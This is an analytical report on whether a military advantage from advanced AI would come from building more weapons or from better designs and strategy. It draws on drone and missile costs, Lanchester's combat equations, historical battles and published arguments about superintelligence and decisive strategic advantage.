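# Production Scale or Better Weapons: Where a Military Advantage from Advanced AI Would Come From

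## Military advantage and what advanced AI could add to it

Advanced AI could strengthen an armed force by improving its weapons, plans and command decisions, or by letting its country build far more weapons than it does now. Different countries could lead in each. Suppose one country has the most capable AI in the world but a modest industrial base, while its rival has AI a year or two behind but can build ten times as many drones and missiles. If they went to war, which one had the advantage would depend on what AI does for each, how long the war lasts, and what counts as winning.

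In this report, production scale means the number of usable weapons an actor can build and replace in a given time. A drone that lacks a warhead, a radio link or a trained crew is not usable and adds nothing to a country's strength. A design lead is an advantage in how well each weapon, plan or command system performs.

### Battles, long wars and world domination

A force can win an engagement, meaning a single fight or raid, without getting any closer to winning the war. One night in March 2026, a two-person Ukrainian crew shot down 23 Russian attack drones, a record for Ukraine's forces, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*. Russia launched more than 54,000 drones of that kind during 2025. At that rate, it launched 23 drones in less than four hours.

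The outcome of a long war depends on how fast each side can replace the weapons it uses. The American air campaign against Iran began at the end of February 2026 and struck more than 13,000 targets in the 39 days before a ceasefire. *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that US forces may have fired more than half of their pre-war inventory of four of the seven key missile types it examined. Rebuilding those stocks will take between one and four years. The report concludes that the United States had enough missiles to keep fighting Iran under any plausible scenario, and that the danger lay in a later war with China, which would use them faster.

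Money does not close such a gap quickly. In its *FY 2027 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System*, the U.S. Department of War requested 3,203 of the newest Patriot interceptors, the missiles that American and allied forces use against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Lockheed Martin makes about 600 a year, so the request equals more than five years of current output. CSIS estimated that the whole cycle, from budget proposal to final delivery, takes about 52 months.

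A decisive strategic advantage, a term used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is far greater than either of these. His 2014 definition, which Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes, requires an actor to have "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The advantage needed depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also distinguishes domination from destruction, because an actor that can destroy its rivals may still be open to attack itself, in which case it has not achieved domination.

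Greater production could win a long war without giving the winner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), a critique of the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligent AI, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that AI would give its first developer such an advantage only if it produced a sudden leap in capability and also undermined existing deterrents, above all nuclear retaliation. If the gains came gradually, rivals could start their own projects and keep rough parity, or intervene before the leader finished.

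Their argument concerns AI projects, but it applies fairly well to factories. A country that builds twice as many drones as its enemy may take territory and exhaust the enemy's army. That does not give it the power to dictate terms to every other state, and a slow industrial build-up gives the others time to respond. Very large numbers of weapons could eventually provide that power, though this is open to dispute. There would have to be enough weapons to change what the opponent was able to do, which is a much stronger requirement than outlasting the opponent at the front.

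A country could dominate others without going to war. Forethought explores a scenario in which the leading AI country grows so much faster than everyone else that it ends up with nearly all of the world's output. The main objection, which also applies to weapons, is technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to others through trade, copying, theft or independent discovery.

### The weapons and what they cost

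Most of the evidence on production against design comes from a small set of weapons, and their prices span four orders of magnitude.

The cheapest is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small aircraft that an operator steers using its camera, usually into its target. It reaches roughly 20 miles. A one-way attack drone flies much further and is also destroyed on impact. The best-known model is the Iranian Shahed, which Russia also builds under the name Geran. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran's Drones Cost a Fraction of the U.S. Weapons Shooting Them Down* describes the Shahed as about 11 feet long, small enough to launch from the back of a truck, and able to travel about 1,200 miles in its long-range version.

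Cruise missiles do a similar job with a heavier warhead and a far more complex airframe. The US Navy has requested 785 Tomahawks, its standard ship-launched cruise missile, for just over $3 billion, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Requests Major Strike Weapons Package in Budget Request* (2026). Interceptors, which shoot down all of these weapons, can be missiles, like the Patriot's, or small drones that crash into other drones.

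Ground robots are the newest arrivals. The Ukrainian TerMIT is a tracked platform that can carry up to 300 kilograms over 20 kilometres, according to a specification sheet from the Ukrainian outlet NV (2025). So far few ground robots fight. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026) reports that the overwhelming majority of that year's orders were for logistics vehicles, with combat models the smallest group. In *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*, Rozouvan (2026) reports that the TerMIT's maker said few of its machines were used in combat, but that combat missions were growing from month to month.

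| Weapon | Example | Rough unit cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | Ukrainian models | $300–400 | Just Security |
| Interceptor drone | Sting (Ukraine) | $2,500 | Just Security |
| Ground robot | TerMIT (Ukraine) | $13,000 | NV |
| One-way attack drone | Shahed (Iran) | $20,000–50,000 | The Spokesman-Review |
| One-way attack drone | LUCAS (United States) | $35,000 | CSIS |
| Interceptor drone | Coyote (United States) | $126,500 | The Spokesman-Review |
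| Cruise missile, air-launched | JASSM (United States) | $2.6 million | CSIS |
| Cruise missile, ship-launched | Tomahawk (United States) | $3.8 million | Naval News, by division |
| Interceptor missile | Patriot PAC-3 MSE (United States) | $4.4 million | U.S. Department of War, by division |

These figures are rough and do not all measure the same thing. The Patriot price is the whole budget request divided by the number of missiles, so it includes engineering and programme support; press reports usually give a little over $3 million per missile. Estimates of the Shahed's cost are less reliable, ranging from $10,000 in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's Shaheds cost $10,000 each* to $80,000 from a British analyst who took an early one apart in 2022. Nobody outside the Russian and Iranian programmes knows the true cost, and it has probably fallen as output has grown.

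The categories also overlap. Russia now flies jet-powered versions of the Geran, which a Ukrainian war charity likens to small cruise missiles. Shooting one down costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the interceptor, according to *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026).

That range is the reason analysts watch the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side spends on an attack or defence divided by what it costs the other side. A defender who fires a $3 million Patriot at a $35,000 Shahed spends about 86 times what the attacker spent, while a defender who uses a $2,500 Sting spends about a fourteenth. Both figures assume that one shot is enough, and they leave out radars and crews. Since the attacking drone is the same in both cases, the difference comes from the design of the interceptor.

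### Where design and production overlap

A cheap weapon can be an advance in design as well as production. The Sting does a job for $2,500 that would otherwise cost $3 million, and the benefit of that design advance is that more weapons can be built. The same is true of the Shahed. When Ukrainians examined one that they had brought down in October 2024, they found that its engine had no starter or flywheel, because someone had worked out that the drone could do without them.

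Better guidance and greater production can bring the same military gain. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* used Ukrainian air force reports up to December 2024 to estimate Russia's cost per target struck, which is the unit cost divided by the share of weapons that get through. About one Shahed in ten got through, so at $35,000 each, the cost was about $350,000 per target, against about $1 million for the most cost-effective Russian missile. If better guidance raised the share from one in ten to one in five, the cost per target would fall to $175,000. Halving the drone's price would reduce the cost per target by the same amount, and doubling factory output would increase the number of targets struck by as much as the better guidance would.

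The measure has limits. It counts a hit from a Shahed the same as a hit from a missile with at least twenty times the payload, and the data did not separate real Shaheds from decoys. It also leaves out jobs that the cheap weapon cannot do. FPV drones, so important in Ukraine, were of no use to the United States against Iran because they could not reach it. CSIS found no good substitute for the Patriot and two other costly interceptor families against ballistic missiles. So the number of weapons a country can build matters only if the design can do the task.

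The design of Iran's Shahed drone was copied faster than the capacity to build it in bulk. American engineers took apart recovered Shaheds and produced their own version, the LUCAS, within months, which ended any design lead Iran had in cheap long-range drones. But when war came, the United States did not have enough LUCAS drones to match the salvos Iran was firing. Just Security makes a similar distinction between copying a design and copying the system around it, by which it means the hundreds of competing Ukrainian firms whose engineers hear from combat units and send back modified drones within weeks.

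### What AI could contribute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including weapons research and strategy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "AGI" differently, for systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform, which could include manual work. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates cognitive work from physical work. An AGI could quickly design a missile factory, for example, but people or machines would still have to build it.

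Which state gains depends partly on whether the technology is AGI or superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman observe that with AGI, a state might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy, whether or not it developed AGI first. They base their argument for a decisive lead on superintelligence.

AI could add to military advantage in four ways. It could do research, which might yield a new kind of weapon or a cheaper version of an old one. It could help with planning and command by choosing targets, assigning interceptors to incoming drones, and working out where the enemy is weak. It could also control weapons directly. A modest form of this already exists in terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight after an operator has chosen the target. Euromaidan Press reports that a new $2,000 Ukrainian interceptor called ZIRKA combines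 terminal guidance with automatic detection and tracking. Lastly, AI could run factories, at first by reducing the cost of each unit and later, if robots become good enough, by replacing the workforce.

Amadori and colleagues collected the military gains that people expect from very advanced AI when they hold what the paper terms the dominance doctrine, the belief that whoever builds it first will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. There are seven:

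- new weapons of mass destruction
- defences against such weapons, good enough to undermine mutual deterrence
- bioweapons
- cyberattacks that might disable an opponent's means of retaliation
- large, tightly coordinated drone swarms
- automated industry with an explosion in production capacity
- "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy

Most of the items on that list depend on design, and cyberattacks hardly need a weapons factory. Only the swarms and the automated industry clearly depend on numbers, although a defence against nuclear missiles might also take thousands of interceptors. The list is a collection of expectations from other people's writing, not evidence that any of the seven will work.

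### Who might move first, and what the dispute is about

Three kinds of actor could be first to turn advanced AI into military power. One is a frontier AI company, which develops the most capable AI models. It would start with the best research and planning but almost no weapons. Another is a state with a large manufacturing base, which would start with the factories. The third is whoever automates industry first, which could be either of the others or someone else.

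One country could easily lead in AI while most factories are elsewhere. In an essay it calls speculative, Forethought expects that even if the United States had a big lead on AGI, most manufacturing would happen in other countries, because most of the world's workers and factories are there and American AI companies would compete to sell their services there. Forethought also considers it "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, though less likely than a country doing so.

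People who have thought about where the advantage would come from hold four positions. The first is that production scale matters most, and the side that can build and replace the most weapons wins, especially if it has what the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls precise mass, meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. The second is that better designs and strategy matter most, and a sufficiently capable AI can make an opponent's numbers count for little. The third is that the first actor to automate industry wins, through an industrial explosion in which factories and robots build more factories and robots. The fourth is that adoption and organisation matter more than production or design, and the advantage goes to the armed force that best reorganises itself around tools its rivals can also get.

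## The case that production scale decides

*The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that if machines do most of the fighting in the next conventional war, the winner will be whoever can combine AI with robotics and build the result "by the million". Its author, who has worked in both AI and military hardware, thinks China is the country that can do this today.

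Most people who argue for production scale are more careful. Michael Horowitz, who coined the term "precise mass", wants the United States to buy cheap weapons alongside expensive ones. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, lists four determinants of military power. Drone-manufacturing capacity comes first, followed by AI capabilities, training data, and the political and organisational ability to use them all, which he thinks is perhaps the most important. He calls for massive investment in these things and could profit from it, because he has stakes in Nvidia and many AI start-ups.

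Combined, these writers' claims make a stronger argument than most of them make individually. AI makes cheap weapons accurate. Faster targeting uses up munitions more quickly, and long wars exhaust the stocks. Countries can also copy a rival's software faster than they can match its factories. If all of this is true, a country with better AI will lose its lead in accuracy well before its rival loses its lead in numbers.

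### How cheap weapons became accurate

In the Second World War, fewer than 20 percent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets, so an air force had to drop many bombs to hit one target. Guided weapons changed that, and from the 1970s the United States chose to have fewer, better weapons. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, explain why almost no other country copied this approach for decades. A country needed satellites and aircraft to find targets, bombers or submarines to carry the weapons, and the guided weapons themselves. All of these were expensive, and using them together took highly trained people.

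Those barriers have since fallen. Manufacturing is cheaper, anyone can buy satellite images, and knowledge of how to guide a weapon has spread as far as the Houthis in Yemen. These changes made precise mass possible, so an armed force no longer has to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones.

AI helps through terminal guidance, which works without a radio link. It takes little computing power, and a country does not need the world's best AI to put it on a drone. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, describe Ukrainian models with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a thousand times fewer than the smallest large language models have. The Ukrainian models run on a small Nvidia computer roughly 14 times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip.

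AI also lets designers leave out the crew. Ferguson points out that a crewed weapon has to be large, fairly slow, safe to operate and able to return. Without a crew, it can be smaller, faster and disposable, "and you can make a lot more of them".

Horowitz (2026), in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*, gives an example from shipbuilding. The US Navy planned a large robotic ship that could also carry sailors, and the first one was going to cost $500 million, partly because sailors need beds, kitchens and heating. The Defiant, a test vessel with no room for a crew, cost about $25 million. The comparison favors the Defiant because it is much smaller and its price excludes weapons and mission systems. But its size also means that yacht yards can build it. The large American shipyards have almost no spare capacity for several years, whereas the country has 86 active smaller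 yards and eight that can build megayachts.

### Using up weapons and replacing them

An army with more accurate weapons might need fewer of them, because each target takes fewer shots to destroy. The production argument works only if the number of targets attacked rises by more than the number of shots per target falls.

In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) expects production to accelerate, partly because of Jevons's paradox. The economist Jevons noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because steam power became worth using for more things. Similarly, an army that can hit a truck or a single soldier for a few hundred dollars will attack targets it would once have ignored. AI also removes a limit on how many attacks a headquarters can manage. Ferguson argues that AI could direct hundreds of thousands of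 weapons a day, which no human organisation could do.

The argument that production scale decides seems right for a long front line, where there are always more soldiers and vehicles to attack. It is less clear for an air campaign against a limited number of bases and factories, where better targeting might complete the campaign sooner.

In a long war, though, even a wealthy country can run short of munitions. Horowitz warns that the shortages exposed by the war with Iran would undermine the US Navy's ability to fight at scale in the Indo-Pacific for more than a few weeks. Iran, a far poorer country, launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in 39 days (*Losing the War of the Future*, Foreign Affairs, 2026), or about 170 a day.

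Horowitz defines affordable mass as "the ability to replace losses as fast as they are likely to occur", a definition borrowed from Mike Benitez, the chief executive of a defence company. By that standard a weapon's price matters less than how quickly it can be replaced, though cheaper weapons are usually quicker to replace. The US Navy plans to buy about 4,500 low-cost missiles by 2031 for $1.6 billion, or roughly $356,000 each. Ten of them would cost as much as one Tomahawk. However, Horowitz warns that earlier programmes suffered delays and poor performance.

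Ferguson goes further and says the United States could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets if it had been able to launch tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day. He thinks Ukraine's use of 10,000 to 20,000 a day proves this is feasible. But the cost depends heavily on the type of drone. Using 20,000 FPV drones a day, at $400 each, would cost $8 million a day. Using the same number of LUCAS drones, which fly much further, would cost $700 million a day.

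### Whether software spreads faster than factories

The production case depends on rivals soon having similar software, because otherwise a country with few factories might compensate with better software. There is decent evidence for this assumption with today's drones. Gupta and Reddie describe small targeting models that run on widely available hardware. They also note that Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export controls.

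Factories are harder to copy than software. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that mass-producing autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components that do not yet exist and a massive expansion of manufacturing. It adds that starting after a major war has begun may be too late. Software-only tools are simpler to build and scale, but they must also overcome technical limits and institutional inertia.

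None of this shows that the most capable AI would spread as easily. A model that recognises a tank is small and fairly well understood, but a system able to run a military research programme might need enormous data centres, and its owner would guard it closely. Data could be a barrier too. Ferguson thinks that China lacks good military training data because it has not fought a war since 1979, and that Ukraine has the best in the world. So the premise looks strong for the software in current drones and much weaker for superintelligence.

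### Lanchester's laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out the usual mathematical argument for numbers during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of units, such as aircraft or tanks, on the first and second sides. Let α be the rate at which one unit on the first side destroys units on the second, and β the rate at which one unit on the second side destroys units on the first.

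Suppose every unit can see the enemy and shoot at it. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dA/dB = βB/(αA), which rearranges to αA dA = βB dB. Integrating both sides shows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. So if αA² is greater than βB² at the start, side B must reach zero first and A wins, which is Lanchester's square law.

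The number of units is squared in this formula because each extra unit adds to its own side's fire and also gives the enemy another target, so the other units on its side are shot at less. A better weapon increases α, or reduces β if it is harder to destroy, but neither α nor β is squared.

A different law applies if units fight a series of duels, or if they cannot see their targets and fire into an area where they think the enemy is. In the second case a side with more units in the area will also lose more of them, so losses depend on both numbers:

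dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

Now dA/dB = β/α, and αA − βB stays constant. Side A wins if αA is greater than βB. This is the linear law, and under it doubling the number of weapons helps a side exactly as much as doubling their effectiveness.

The choice of law makes a large difference. A side outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as effective to draw level under the square law, but only three times as effective under the linear law. If 1,000 units with fourfold effectiveness meet 3,000 ordinary ones, the two laws produce different winners:

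| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the 1,000 better units | 4 × 1,000² = 4 million | 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 |
| Strength of the 3,000 ordinary units | 3,000² = 9 million | 3,000 |
| Winner | The larger side | The smaller side |
| Winner's surviving units | √(9 million − 4 million) ≈ 2,236 | (4,000 − 3,000) ÷ 4 = 250 |

These equations describe one battle with no reinforcements. To represent a long war, suppose that side A also builds p units a month and side B builds q:

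dA/dt = p − βB

dB/dt = q − αA

The outcome now depends on the gap √α·A − √β·B. If neither side starts with a stock of weapons, the gap begins at zero and widens steadily in A's favour if √α·p is greater than √β·q. So A wins if αp² is greater than βq². This is the square law again, with monthly output in place of the size of the army, and it is probably the best mathematical statement of the production case. A country that builds three times as many weapons as its enemy can win unless the enemy's weapons are more than nine times as good.

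### When a better weapon is worth its price

The same equations give a rule for buying weapons. Suppose two countries have equal budgets, and one buys a weapon that costs k times as much as the other's, so it has 1/k as many. To win, its weapon must be more than k times as effective under the linear law and more than k² times as effective under the square law. Under the square law, a weapon at twice the price must be more than four times as effective, and one at ten times the price more than a hundred times as effective.

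Burdette and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to AI in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). They asked whether AI would favour larger forces or better ones, the side that hides or the side that searches, central or local command, and attackers or defenders in cyberspace. They concluded that American forces should look for ways to use AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Mission command means that senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them.

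The analysts' main example of quality is the Messerschmitt Me 262, the German jet fighter of the Second World War. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, they estimate that it was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Under the square law, three Mustangs for every jet would have cancelled that advantage. They suggest that nine to one is about the largest advantage in quality anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

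They then estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. By the rule above, the J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective to justify its price, far beyond the supposed maximum of nine. Even at nine, the other side could match each J-20 with three robots that together cost 64 percent as much. In the past, the side that relied on numbers had to outspend its opponent, but with AI it might spend less and still have the stronger force. The robots also need no pilot training, and an air force could store them for years like missiles.

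ScienceBlog illustrates this with 950 cheap drones against 300 fighters that are nine times as lethal, and reports that the drones win "Every time". Under the square law the drones do win, with about 300 left. But they win every time only because the equations leave out chance, and the margin is narrow enough that the fighters would win if they were eleven times as lethal.

So a lot depends on whether nine to one is the limit. That ratio comes from comparing two aircraft that human engineers designed in the 1940s. It may be a sensible guide to a contest between the United States and China over the next few years, but it is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could design.

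### Where the model breaks down

The square law assumes that every unit can find an enemy to shoot at. A hidden force has an advantage because it can aim at the enemy, while the enemy can only fire at an area. Horowitz and Schwartz make this point about submarines and stealth aircraft, which they expect to survive even when sensors are everywhere. Having many accurate weapons does not help an opponent that cannot locate these submarines and aircraft. That is one reason they want a mix of cheap weapons to overwhelm the enemy's defences and expensive ones to destroy the most important targets.

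Terrain and range can also keep much of a large force out of the fight. Suppose a narrow pass lets only 1,000 of the 3,000 ordinary units fight at a time, with each later thousand arriving after the previous one has been wiped out. Applying the square law to each round leaves the smaller side with 866 units after the first, 707 after the second and 500 after the third. It wins, although it lost when everyone could fight at once. Shortages of launchers, radio channels or trained operators would restrict a drone force in a similar way.

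Lanchester's equations also assume that a surviving unit keeps shooting, which is wrong for a drone that explodes on impact. For such weapons, Davis also uses the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer who studied missile battles between ships. In the simplest version, the number of targets destroyed equals the number of accurate shots the defender fails to stop, divided by the number of hits needed to destroy one target.

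If 100 drones attack a defence that can stop 80, 20 get through. If 200 attack, 120 get through, so doubling the attack multiplies the damage by six. This is an even stronger argument for numbers than the square law. But the same arithmetic can favour the defender, because a defence that can stop 200 drones lets none through in either attack. A cheap and effective interceptor could therefore make a large stock of drones almost useless until the attacker built many more.

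Tests against real battles have given mixed results. In 1954 the operations researcher J. H. Engel showed that the square law closely matched the daily strength of American forces on Iwo Jima in 1945. But he had no daily figures for the Japanese, and he took his values of α and β from the battle he was trying to explain. Researchers later obtained daily records for both sides at Kursk in 1943 and in the Ardennes in 1944–45. Studies of those battles disagreed about which law fitted better, and in 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes found that none of the basic laws fitted well.

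There is cruder evidence that numbers matter at sea. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Bigger Fleets Win* examines 28 naval wars and finds that the larger fleet won 25, while a smaller fleet with better technology won the other three. The paper limits its claim to navies of equal professional competence. It is also hard to know how much of the larger fleets' success was due to their size, since states with large fleets often had more money and more allies.

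Lanchester's laws are useful for finding out what someone who prefers quality or quantity has to believe, but they are a poor way to predict who will win. Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker (2024) describe American plans for large numbers of cheap, uncrewed weapons as a wager, which seems fair.

### The Second World War

The main precedent for the production case is the Allied victory in 1945. The United States alone built around 300,000 military aircraft during the war, according to Horowitz and Schwartz, and today it has fewer than 5,000. The Allies made far more aircraft, ships and vehicles than Germany and Japan, so they could withstand losses that their enemies could not. On this view, Germany's better weapons arrived too late and were too few to matter.

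Output was only one of several causes of the Allied victory in the Second World War. The Allies also had more people and more oil, and they read many of their enemies' coded messages. The Soviet army did most of the fighting against Germany on land. France fell in 1940 even though the Allied armies there had more tanks than the Germans, because the Germans used theirs better.

Even German production fits the argument badly. Germany built more aircraft in 1944 than in any earlier year of the war, but that was also the year it lost control of its own skies. It no longer had enough fuel or trained pilots, so it could not use many of the new aircraft. The Me 262 suffered from the same shortages. Its defeat shows that a small force of excellent aircraft can lose, but it doesn't show that numbers alone were enough, because the Mustangs never had to beat a well-fuelled jet force with experienced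 pilots.

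## The case that better designs and strategy decide

The Me 262 was about one generation ahead of the Mustang. People who think design matters most expect advanced AI to open a much wider gap within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. One essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, covers the research, and another, *The Free World Must Prevail*, covers the military consequences.

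His argument needs five premises:

1. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it will go from AGI to superintelligence in about a year.
2. Superintelligence will then do weapons research, and get through decades of military progress in a few years.
3. A country a year or two ahead in AI will therefore have weapons a generation or more ahead.
4. Weapons that far ahead can defeat an army of similar or greater size.
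5. The leader can put the new weapons into service before its rivals copy them or steal the AI.

### From faster research to better weapons

Aschenbrenner estimates that soon after AI can automate research, the available computers could run AI systems equivalent to 100 million human researchers, but working at up to 100 times human speed. A leading AI company had a few hundred researchers. The algorithms used to train and run AI were becoming about three times more efficient each year. He expects automated researchers to make ten years of such gains in one year, though he does not expect progress to become a million times faster.

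The main obstacle is computing power. AI researchers have to run experiments, and 100 million automated researchers would share the same chips. Aschenbrenner answers that they would choose better experiments and make fewer errors, and so get at least ten times as much out of each chip. The best objection he has heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to frontier AI if research effort matters so much. Bradbury's explanation was that they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that many of them worked on the wrong problems and did not know what the companies knew. That is plausible, but the tenfold gain is still his judgement, and nobody has measured it.

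Weapons research should be harder to speed up than AI research, because AI research happens entirely on computers while missiles have to be flight-tested. Aschenbrenner thinks developing robots will delay progress by a few years at most. He imagines the military progress of the twentieth century, from horses and rifles to stealth aircraft, happening in less than a decade.

At that pace, one year of research is worth a little over ten ordinary years. A lead of two or three years in AI would produce a lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons. A lead of six months would produce only about five, and armed forces often fight with equipment five years older than their enemy's. Aschenbrenner also claims that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but this requires a different argument. In a very fast takeoff, a few months might separate a country with superintelligence from one whose AI was only as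 good as people. The leader could then attack by hacking, or with a small number of drones, before it had built much.

### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, as evidence that better weapons beat large armies. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and by his account the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He credits the coalition's guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust.

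The defence analyst Stephen Biddle had already offered another explanation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He found that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis across the theatre, which weakens Aschenbrenner's example. But numbers do not explain the result either, because in several of the hardest battles the two sides were about equal or the Iraqis had more. At the Battle of 73 Easting, 68 American armoured vehicles attacked a larger Iraqi force in prepared positions in the open desert and destroyed it, losing one vehicle to Iraqi fire.

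Technology alone also explains the evidence poorly. The US Marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army, which had much better ones. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, Army units with those better tanks almost always lost to a well-drilled opposing force simulating Soviet T-72s, the model Iraq's best troops used.

Biddle concluded that technology and skill had multiplied each other. The Iraqis piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which showed the Americans where they were and did not stop a shell. Their outposts also failed to warn them of the attack, so many crews were probably out of their tanks when it began. He used a computer simulation of 73 Easting to see what would have happened without these two mistakes, or without some of the American technology:

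| Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both, as in 1991 | All of it | 2 |
| No warning | All of it | 5 |
| Poor positions | All of it | About 2 |
| Neither | All of it | Almost 50 |
| Both | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Both | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |

Correcting only one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis, but when both were corrected, the Americans lost most of their vehicles and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. The attackers' skill also mattered. When Biddle spread out the American formation, as a poorly trained unit might, it lost more than 25 vehicles despite having every other advantage.

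This is a simulation of a single battle, and other analysts disagreed with Biddle. Daryl Press argued that either the coalition's technology or its skill alone would have been enough. He said that in the battle at Wadi Al Batin, Iraqi shells could not get through American armour even at close range. In his 1997 *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle replied that the Iraqis had destroyed four of the best American tanks there, and that at least 76 T-72s had scored no more than 11 hits from point-blank range.

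Biddle better explains why coalition losses were so low, but Press asked why the victory was so one-sided, which is closer to the question of who wins. Biddle agrees that the coalition's victory was no surprise. The coalition also had far larger economies behind it than Iraq did, so the war did not test whether better weapons can beat greater production.

Biddle's findings could still support Aschenbrenner's argument. If AI provided skill as well as technology, by planning attacks and spotting the enemy's mistakes, the two might again multiply each other's effects. But an enemy whose AI was a year behind could use that AI to find its own mistakes first, since basic precautions such as digging in tanks and posting lookouts do not require superintelligence.

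### Superweapons and temporary leads

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar argument without using the Gulf War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded an AI data company. They describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and they distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents still worked, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroyed critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overcome nuclear deterrence as well. A state with a design lead could therefore win a conventional war and still be far from dominating the world.

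They do not think design alone is enough. One of their tables separates technical problems, which have clear solutions, from "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and need constant adaptation. They class designing military drones as a technical problem and securing the supply chains as a wicked one.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a more modest claim. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he hopes democracies will have enough economic and military strength to keep autocracies from conquering or sabotaging them, and suggests that they could turn a temporary lead in AI into a "durable advantage". This would not require a single decisive weapon, as long as the lead helped democracies stay ahead, for instance because the best AI also does the best AI research.

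### Using the same weapons better

A country could also gain an advantage by using its existing weapons more cleverly. CSIS's *War and the Modern Battlefield* describes networks of sensors, weapons and headquarters in which the speed of decisions matters more than traditional mass. *Obstructive Warfare*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, is more guarded. It says "optimistic futurists" expect AI to help commanders understand a situation and decide faster.

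Coordination can let an attacker hit more targets with the same number of drones. Suppose 100 drones each pick a target at random from 100 trucks, and every drone hits what it aims at. Some drones will pick the same truck as others, so together they will hit only about 63. If software assigns each drone a different truck, they will hit all 100. Without the software, the attacker would need about 460 drones to hit 99.

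Deception makes the enemy waste its weapons. Suppose a defender has 40 interceptors and faces 100 drones, 60 of which are decoys. If the defender cannot tell the decoys from the armed drones, it will stop 16 of the 40 armed drones on average, and 24 will get through. If its software can tell them apart, it can stop all 40. Without that software, it would need 100 interceptors to be sure of stopping all 40, so the software is worth 60 interceptors.

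But if the attacker sends 80 armed drones, at least 40 will get through however well the defender chooses its targets. Better allocation gets the most out of a stock of weapons, but once every shot goes to the right target, the only way to improve is to have more weapons.

Deception also had a limited effect in 1991. The coalition secretly moved its main ground forces west, around the end of the Iraqi line. Biddle doubts that this move explains the coalition's low losses, because the main battles against Iraq's best troops were frontal attacks from the direction the Iraqis expected.

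Aschenbrenner's more dramatic example of strategy is Hernán Cortés, who conquered an Aztec empire of several million people in the early 1500s with about 500 Spaniards. Aschenbrenner credits better technology and "strategic and diplomatic cunning". But Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large share of the defenders. His diplomacy helped largely by getting him a bigger army, so the conquest is weak evidence that numbers don't matter. A superintelligent strategist might also gain a bigger army through diplomacy, which would make it dangerous.

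### Why software can spread through an army quickly

A new missile needs a production line, trained workers and a supply of parts, but a better targeting program needs none of these if the weapons already carry a suitable computer and sensors. Once the program works, copying it costs almost nothing, and ten thousand drones can receive it as soon as one can.

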